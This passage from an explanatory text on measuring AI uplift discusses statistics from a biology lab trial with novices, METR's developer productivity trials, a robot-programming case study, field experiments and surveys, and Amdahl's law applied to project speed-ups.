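The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Parry and colleagues asked again after revealing the results, and 65 forecasters answered. Thirty left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and a change this small is reasonable for such an imprecise result. When the forecasters imagined a future trial with a clearer result, in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

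They also predicted the model group's success rate if the trial were repeated, and their median prediction was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. If they are right about 2030 and the control group stays at 6.6%, researchers will need about 650 people per group to detect the difference. A trial of the original size would probably be inconclusive again.

### What the step-level results add

Hong and colleagues also broke the three core tasks and the RNA task into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the right ones. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.)

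The 22 steps were not independent, because everyone who completed the fourth step of a task had also completed the first three. A few additional capable people in one group could therefore put it ahead on nearly every step, even if the models did nothing. If the steps had been independent and the models had done nothing, a lead on at least 21 would have been extremely unlikely.

The count also depends on which thresholds researchers choose. Before the trial, they registered a milestone, or partial success, for each task. On the milestone for producing the virus, the model group was slightly behind, at 13.0% against 13.2%. The 22 steps include a lower threshold instead of that milestone, which would have been a second exception.

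A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. This suggests that models helped, but it isn't conclusive for any single task.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in people's ability and in task difficulty. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means the effect has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that access to AI improves the chance of success.

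This estimate deserves some weight because it uses more of the data than the primary outcome does. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. "Typical" also means typical of a hypothetical set of similar tasks, and five tasks are a small sample of that set. The interval's upper limit happens to be 2.62, the same as for the primary outcome, but here it refers to a single task, not the whole sequence.

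### Whether gains on steps multiply

As with the 20 facts that the buoy's design needed, the chances of independent steps multiply. Suppose a project needs three steps, and each succeeds 40% of the time without AI and 56% with it, which is 1.4 times as often. Then

without AI: 0.40³ = 6.4%

with AI: 0.56³ = 17.6%

A modest 1.4-fold gain on each of the three steps would multiply the number of finished projects by 1.4³, or about 2.7. That is slightly above the trial's upper limit of 2.62 for all three core tasks, so the trial is weak evidence against a gain that large.

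Gains on real steps may not multiply in this way. In the trial, the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Multiplying the control group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, or about one of its 76 people, but five completed all three. One reason is that participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. People who were good at one task were probably also good at the others. If exactly the same people succeed at every step, a 1.4-fold gain on each step produces only a 1.4-fold gain on the whole project.

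Models may also help with some steps and not with others. Multiplying the three ratios the trial measured (1.25, 0.85 and 1.54) gives about 1.6. A step that already goes well has little room to improve, since a success rate of 82% can't rise by a factor of 1.4.

A model might also help weaker participants through an early step, after which they fail at a later one. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without, but only four of the 14 also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but the result is an example of how a group can do better on one step without finishing more often.

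The gain on the whole project could also be larger than the product of the gains on its steps. Somebody who grows cells six days sooner in an eight-week trial has more time for everything else. In their combined analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold gain in completing the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate gives no sign that gains compound, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

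### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded at least one image for a model to analyse. They still watched a lot of video, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

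Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but the evidence is weak because their interval is compatible with heavy users having anything from somewhat worse to much better odds of success. People who were stuck may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Participants with access to models requested materials for assembling DNA sooner than the control group, but they requested the *correct* materials at about the same rate, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding participants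 back.

Over half of the control group managed to grow cells, and models seemed to help, even though the work depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The models failed at choosing the right pieces of DNA, a problem that somebody can solve at a desk. Collins's laser builders might lead us to expect nearly the opposite. Better models can fix errors like those in the DNA task. Rodriguez and colleagues show that the accuracy of advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026, so the trial probably understates what a current model could do on that task. More accurate advice still might not lead to more finished projects if participants then get stuck on another step.

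### Many measurements along a modular task

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT running on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and five had only the internet. Each participant could try twice.

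| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gap is 40 percentage points on the first measure and 20 on the others. Even the larger gap could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference, people using it would still do at least this well on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

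Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and draw design lessons from it. They argue that a good laboratory task should be safe, hard enough that few people can finish it without AI, similar to what the people of concern would do, divided into segments, and scored objectively. Participants should be able to attempt each segment even if they failed the one before.

In the invented buoy table, 8 of the 20 teams that passed the harbour test without AI went on to collect 26 weeks of readings (40%), compared with 8 of 24 with AI (33%). The rate may be lower with AI because the 24 teams include some weak ones that would never have passed the harbour test without it, rather than because the model hurts at the last stage. This selection effect can arise even though a lottery decided which teams got AI, because AI can affect which teams reach the last stage. Researchers could avoid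 it by giving every team an identical, tested buoy and measuring how long each team keeps it running.

However, testing segments separately can miss how a team's early mistakes affect its later work. For example, a team that chose too small a battery no longer has to deal with that mistake once it receives a tested buoy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their trial. Participants never joined the core tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers provided the equipment and materials. Even the trial's "end-to-end" outcome was therefore a proxy for the whole process.

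Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise against designing such studies around statistical significance because, they argue, people differ too much and the studies are too small. They would rather record many things at each segment, including the number and type of mistakes, and watch closely how people use the AI. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. Volunteers repeatedly received instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown this problem, which a developer could learn from.

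They are right that such observations can explain a result, but their advice goes too far, because a study still needs enough participants to compare people with and without AI. Watching five people with AI get confused doesn't show how many would have been confused without it. Measuring many things also makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues take a safer approach. They name one primary outcome and a few milestones beforehand, then report everything else as exploratory.

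Choosing a task that few people can finish without AI prevents a ceiling effect, in which nearly everybody succeeds and AI has no room to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making tasks harder with short deadlines or mislabelled samples. But if the task becomes too hard even for people with AI, the trial will have a floor effect, in which nearly everybody fails. A larger pilot that includes people with and without AI could find the right level of difficulty. The Active Site researchers ran pilots, but these suggested that the work would be much easier for novices than it was.

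### Cost, and the case for testing experts

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a post that one of its authors wrote for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The post estimates that two well-known sets of biology test questions cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so a trial is not necessarily more expensive than a benchmark. Enrolling 317 people per group at that rate would cost about $7.9 million, but the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

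Staff and time were harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each new model.

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. They argue that models will first help people with partial training, who can ask better questions, recognise bad answers and use the equipment. In their view, the danger from more skilled people will have been growing for years by the time complete novices succeed. Past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists with graduate degrees. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that uplift depends on what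 users already know. It expects specialists in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and specialists in the field itself to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

Testing novices is still useful. They far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small rise in their success rate could matter. They are also easier to recruit and more similar to one another, which makes the comparison more precise. Before this trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do the work without AI. The control group's 6.6% success rate gives later studies a useful baseline, though it applies only when participants are given the materials and have eight weeks to finish.

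But a result for novices can't answer the critics' question about skilled people. The METR post agrees that trials with experts are needed and urges researchers to start piloting them now, but warns that they will be substantially harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and research on dual-use topics, which could serve good or harmful ends, needs closer oversight. Success is also harder to define. Assessors can check whether a novice has completed an established procedure, but if experts design something new, there may be no answer key, and it might take months to find out whether the design works.

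Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. Researchers can partly deal with this by running a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a comparable task without it, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between them. If the correlation between experts' two scores is r, a crossover trial needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with two separate groups. When r is 0.6, a crossover trial with 40 experts provides as much information as a two-group trial with 200.

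This works best for tasks that take hours or days. An expert who learns a better method from the model in the first task can use it in the second, so their results without AI may partly reflect the model's help. The two tasks also have to be equally difficult, or at least balanced so that each is done equally often with AI. Preventing carryover and matching or balancing the tasks both get harder as projects get longer, and few experts will agree to spend a year on two projects, such as building two buoys.

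## Trials with engineers on their own work

Experts who would not build two buoys for a trial may still let researchers decide whether they can use AI on each of their next 15 small jobs. Software developers suit this kind of trial especially well because their work already comes as a list of separate tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, used such lists to test AI tools and found that the tools slowed the developers down.

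### Letting chance assign the tasks

Each developer in METR's trial listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. The tasks were listed first because developers who knew the assignments might have picked easier tasks for one condition. Listing them first also keeps the task being measured the same, even if AI leads a developer to write more lines of code or split the job into more pieces.

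Researchers could instead randomise people, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. This is closer to how a firm issues licences, and it avoids carryover from tasks with AI to tasks without it. But it takes far more developers. If one developer's task times correlate at 0.2, 15 of their tasks provide about as much information as four independent tasks, by the formula given earlier for papers that repeat each other. At that rate, 240 tasks by 16 developers would count as about 63 independent tasks. Randomising tasks lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, as in a crossover trial.

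When everyone does the same task, participants can't choose which tasks enter the study, and researchers can grade all the results with the same test. But the task is less realistic. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which developers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript and were 56% faster with AI. The model had probably seen many similar servers in training, and the developers didn't have years of experience with the code to draw on.

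### Experienced developers took longer with AI

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any AI tools or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it didn't, they could still use search engines, some of which include AI.

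The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, each taking about two hours. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

A simple comparison of the average times gives 34%, because slightly harder tasks happened to land in the AI condition. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

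log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, and a value of 0.174 for b gives 19%. Because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, the correction doesn't bias the comparison.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

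The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. They had some idea of which tasks suited AI but overestimated how much it would help. In a later survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value, perhaps because they knew about this overestimate.

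#### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they had the most experience with. The projects were large and complicated. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.

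The last explanation resembles Collins's account of the laser builders. Developers rely on knowledge of a project that nobody has written down, such as why an odd line of code has to stay to handle old data. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor to the project.

These explanations are tentative because they depend on small subsets of the data. For example, AI appeared to speed up the only developer thought to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor by roughly 25%, which suggested that practice might reverse the result. After the paper appeared online, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours' experience before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and the combined estimate for the two was about zero.

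#### How far to trust the result

Several checks supported the finding of a slowdown. The researchers watched recordings of the developers' screens and found AI use in three of 54 tasks where it was not allowed. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when timed from the recordings and 24% when timed from the developers' own reports. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.

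However, the trial included only 16 developers. The researchers calculated the interval from 2% to 39% with tasks as the unit of analysis, and they report a somewhat wider one when they also allow for the choice of developers. The wider interval could include no effect, since the original lower limit was only 2%. The trial is stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that AI slowed the developers down, because a saving of 24% lies far outside the interval. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better tools could change the result even for these developers.

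### The follow-up trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including some small, recent ones.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
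|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the follow-up are consistent with no effect, but the evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 for the original group to 0.82 for the developers who returned. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for this fall is roughly 5% to 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have differed from the six who did not.

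METR nevertheless calls the follow-up data an unreliable guide to AI's effect. During 2025, many developers adopted programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A growing share of developers then refused to join a study that required them to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

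METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so we can't tell how many of the refusals were due to better tools and how many to lower pay. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so differences in completion time may partly reflect differences in what they produced.

### How withheld tasks shrink the measured effect

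Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, 60 would take 9.5 hours each and the other 40 would take two. The total is 1,000 hours without AI and 650 with it, so the true saving is 35%. But the developer doesn't want to risk having to do the 40 fast tasks by hand, so they withhold some of them from the study.

| Fast tasks withheld | Tasks in the study | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
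|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 650 | 35% |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 630 | 30% |
| 30 | 70 | 700 | 590 | 16% |
| 40 | 60 | 600 | 570 | 5% |

If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 fast tasks, the study measures a saving of 16%, less than half of the true figure. The coin flip works correctly in every row, but it balances only the tasks that developers submit, so it can't correct for the ones they withhold. METR's regression averages logarithms instead of hours, so it would give a saving of 49% for the full list and 24% with those tasks withheld, but the bias would be similar.

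The bias in METR's trial may have been smaller than this. METR reports the share of developers who withheld tasks, but not the share of tasks they withheld. If four out of ten developers withheld 30 fast tasks each and the other six withheld none, the measured saving would be 29%. But this calculation leaves out the developers who refused to take part, and they may have had the most to gain from AI.

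METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. This is plausible, since developers in the first trial could tell to some extent which tasks suited AI. But the same developers greatly overestimated the time that AI would save them, so AI may not have sped up the withheld tasks as much as they expected. The confidence interval for the estimated lower bound also includes a slowdown.

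METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers follow the rules. It also considers randomising developers rather than tasks, which would stop them withholding individual tasks but might lead more of them to refuse to take part. Researchers could also allow AI on 80% of tasks instead of half, so that developers give up less by taking part, but this would require about 56% more tasks for the same precision. Asking developers to list the tasks they withhold, with forecasts, would at least show how much work is missing.

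### Timing people who run several agents

Some developers in the follow-up had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an agent did it. Suppose a developer starts three agents at nine o'clock, each on a task that would take two hours by hand. All three finish at noon, and the developer spends half an hour instructing and checking each one.

| What the researcher times | Without AI | With AI | Change |
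|---|---|---|---|
| One task from start to finish | 2 hours | 3 hours | +50% |
| The developer's attention to one task | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | −75% |
| All three tasks from start to finish | 6 hours | 3 hours | −50% |

All three measurements are accurate. A customer waiting for one urgent repair would care about the first. An employer would care more about the third, or about the second if the developer uses the remaining hour and a half productively. A trial that asks people how long they spent on each task may get a mixture of all three.

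Working on tasks in parallel can also mix up the two conditions. While the agents run, the developer may work by hand on a task randomly assigned to be done without AI. If the agents keep interrupting, that task takes longer, and the researchers count the extra time as time spent working without AI, even though AI caused it. This would make AI look more helpful than it is. Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning whole days or weeks to each condition and counting what the developer finishes, but then they no longer have a fixed amount of work to compare.

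### Comparing two models on one task

Researchers can reduce refusals by giving every participant an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants each had eight hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an AI model further training. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5.

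Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up, or 45% less time. Nobody could withhold a task, because there was only one. The researchers counted only active human work toward the eight hours, not time spent waiting for a model.

Everyone in the pilot had a model, so we can't tell how long the work would have taken without AI. The speed-up may also sound more impressive than the difference in the finished programs. If most of the improvement comes in the first four hours and very little after that, people using one model can match the other group's final result in about half the time but finish with programs that run only slightly faster. The pilot also used a single task with a score that a computer can measure precisely, and such tasks are only a small part of what engineers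 do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at real research inside a company, but it was not a randomised trial.

### Robot programmers with an agent on site

Results from studies of ordinary programming may not apply to engineers who program industrial robots, because they use specialised languages and check their code by watching a simulated robot. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four such engineers, each with at least seven years' experience, at AKE Technologies, a company that automates production lines.

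AKE doesn't let its engineers send customers' code to outside servers, so they used Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. It ran on AKE's own server, which had a single graphics processor. This system was probably much weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026.

The head of the team set six types of task based on real projects: extending a program, documenting one, finding eight planted errors, reversing a robot's path, creating paths between many positions, and stacking batteries. Each had a time limit of 30 to 60 minutes. On the first day, two engineers used the agent for the first three types and worked without AI on the others, while the other two engineers did the opposite. Eight weeks later, the pairs swapped and did new versions of the tasks, although one engineer missed the second day.

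The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it.

| Engineer | Use of AI before the study | Finished with the agent | Finished without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Weekly | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| D2 | Almost daily | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| D3 | A few times a month | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| D4 | Rarely or never | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The team head also gave the solutions made with the agent lower average marks for how well they worked, but he knew which solutions had been made with it. The agent's first answers were often a good start, but whenever the engineers asked for even a trivial change, such as adding a comma, it rewrote large parts of the code. As the conversations grew longer, it drifted away from correct solutions. It also could not see the simulated robot.

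#### What the two days show about learning

Fares and Herbold conclude that results with the agent improved as the engineers learned and the agent was adapted to their work, but the evidence is mixed. The engineers finished 3 of 12 tasks with the agent on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second. The agent's solutions followed AKE's programming standards in 2 of 10 cases on the first day and 5 of 8 on the second, but the researchers had redesigned the agent between the two days and given it the programming manual. Without AI, 6 of 10 solutions followed the standards on the first day and 1 of 7 on the second, so the two days' tasks may have differed in how easily people could break the rules.

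The engineers also reported spending less time thinking about how to solve each task. With the agent, the average fell from 12.8 minutes to 8.2, but it fell almost as much without AI, from 8.8 to 4.3. They may have become familiar with the types of task. The clearest sign of learning is that nobody complained about the agent's text-only interface after the second day, although several had found it difficult after the first. Researchers could separate the causes by leaving the agent unchanged for half of the engineers, but that would take far more than four people.

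#### What four people cannot show

The 42 results come from only four people, each with their own habits, so they can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, a gap as large as 4 of 21 against 14 of 21 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. All four people finished a larger share of tasks without the agent. If the agent had no effect, all four would still do better under the same condition 12.5% of the time, so a unanimous result from four people can't reach the usual 5% significance level. Fares and Herbold accept this limit and call their work a case study.

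They also conclude that experience with AI mattered more to success with the agent than experience with robots. D2 used AI the most and finished the most tasks with the agent, but also finished the most without it, so D2 may just have been the fastest engineer. D3 used AI much less often than D2 but finished the same share of tasks with the agent.

The one reported exception to the poor results is creating paths between positions, which involves a lot of repetitive code. The agent's solutions to this task worked at least as well as the engineers' own. D2 was faster with the agent, taking 15 minutes instead of 18, but D1 was slower, taking 20 minutes instead of 15. D4 finished in 23 minutes without the agent and ran out of time at 45 minutes with it. These three pairs of times don't establish that the agent saves time, though it makes sense that one would help with repetitive code.

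### Larger experiments with older tools

Much larger experiments found the opposite of METR's first result. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks. If task size did not change, this is equivalent to 21% less time per task.

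Even with thousands of developers, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Developers vary greatly in how much work they complete, and in these experiments those differences did not cancel out as they do when researchers assign tasks at random.

The company experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, with models that Becker and colleagues class as older than GPT-4. The tools in METR's first trial were much more capable, yet they slowed developers down. One explanation is that the developers differed. METR chose people who knew their projects extremely well, whereas the company experiments included many less experienced developers, who gained more from the assistant.

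The trials also measured different outcomes. The companies counted pull requests, which are sets of changes a developer proposes to add to a program, while Becker and colleagues measured hours per task. A developer who divides the same work into five pull requests instead of four appears 25% more productive. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before the coin flip, but their design misses any benefit from taking on additional work that AI has made easier. Neither outcome measures the value of the work, which also depends on which tasks people choose to do once they have AI (METR, 2026).

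## From faster tasks to finished projects

AI can speed up many of a project's tasks but shorten the project only slightly, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Suppose the buoy project takes 50 weeks without AI. The team spends 15 weeks reading, designing and programming, 9 weeks building the buoy and testing it in a harbour, and 26 weeks collecting readings at sea. If AI cuts the first 15 weeks to 1.5, making that part ten times as fast, the whole project still takes 36.5 weeks, so it is only 1.37 times as fast.

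The general formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in the 1960s to show the limits of running a program on many processors at once:

speed-up of the project = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

where s is the share of the original time that gets faster and f is how many times as fast it becomes. With s = 0.3 and f = 10, this gives 1/(0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37. As f grows, the result approaches 1/(1 − s), or about 1.43. Making the desk work 100 times as fast instead of ten would save the team less than a week and a half more. No model can hurry the sea trial, because the team has to find out whether the buoy lasts 26 weeks, and marine organisms grow on the sensor at their own pace.

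The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another. If one team member programs the buoy while a workshop machines its housing, and the machining takes longer, faster programming doesn't shorten the project.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's formula also assumes that people do the same work as before, so it can underestimate the time saved. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first buoy fails and the team has to repeat the whole sea trial once. If better advice lowers that chance to 25%, it saves 6.5 weeks on average without making any task faster. The team could also reorganise its work, for example by using the time it saved on design to prepare two different buoys and test both in the same 26 weeks.

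AI can also make new projects feasible. A team that would have bought a program to display its readings might now write one. The formula can't describe this gain, because without AI the team would have spent no time programming the display. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said that their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Malo and colleagues point out that these answers don't show how much money the organisations saved or whether the home-made tools are reliable.

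The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the slow part of the project takes no longer than before. If the team produces ten designs instead of two, somebody has to check all ten.

### Speed gain and value gain

Once people change which tasks they do, the speed gain (how much faster they do given tasks with AI) can differ from the value gain (how much more useful work they produce). An engineer might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other four building a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours, so the speed gain is 156/40 = 3.9. But she would never have spent 120 hours on that website. If the website is worth as much to her employer as six hours of ordinary work, her week is worth 42 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, and the value gain is 42/40 = 1.05.

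METR used this example, without the estimate of the website's worth, to explain a survey it ran between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. They reported a median speed gain of 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

Respondents answered three questions about value. They estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answered two months to the first question should answer one half to the third, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. METR had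 also expected higher answers to the question about copies than to the one about months, because several people need time to coordinate, but did not clearly find this.

Respondents put their value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR scored each response for contradictions, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%, and removed ten of the original 359. About a third had no such problems. The value measures correlated moderately, which suggests that most people answered with some care, but someone who overestimates AI's benefit will probably do so on every question.

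There are other reasons to doubt the survey's results. METR found respondents through GitHub, conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to answer. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had also overestimated their time savings, by about 40 percentage points.

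The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. Nobody had to pay, so this is a less concrete test of value than it looks. METR estimated the salaries with an AI model, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, and asking managers instead of individual workers how much more their staff produce with AI.

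### A company that set out to double its output

Records of what people produced avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into a program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

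Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a new target, a change in the kind of work or a busy season could also have raised the number.

The researchers therefore compared each developer with their earlier record, and with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is a 25% increase (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between developers and any change that affects everybody equally.

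With these controls, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest came as they used it more. The later gain is only an association, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18% over the whole period, compared with 22% from the main method. Neither of the two lower estimates was significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

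The method works only if developers who adopted AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output relative to colleagues was flat before they adopted AI, which is reassuring. But developers chose when to start, and if some also began working harder that month, AI would look better than it is. The researchers found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

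#### Who checked the extra code

The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but there were only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Among changes of similar size, those the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

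The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality when reviewers have become less thorough, and a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert. The researchers had no data on defects or service failures.

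The gain also varied with the age of the project, from 44% in projects started since 2022 to 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

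### From written code to released software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, from lines of code to releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish. The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. The table gives the percentage increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

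| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148.3 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | not estimated | 30.5 |

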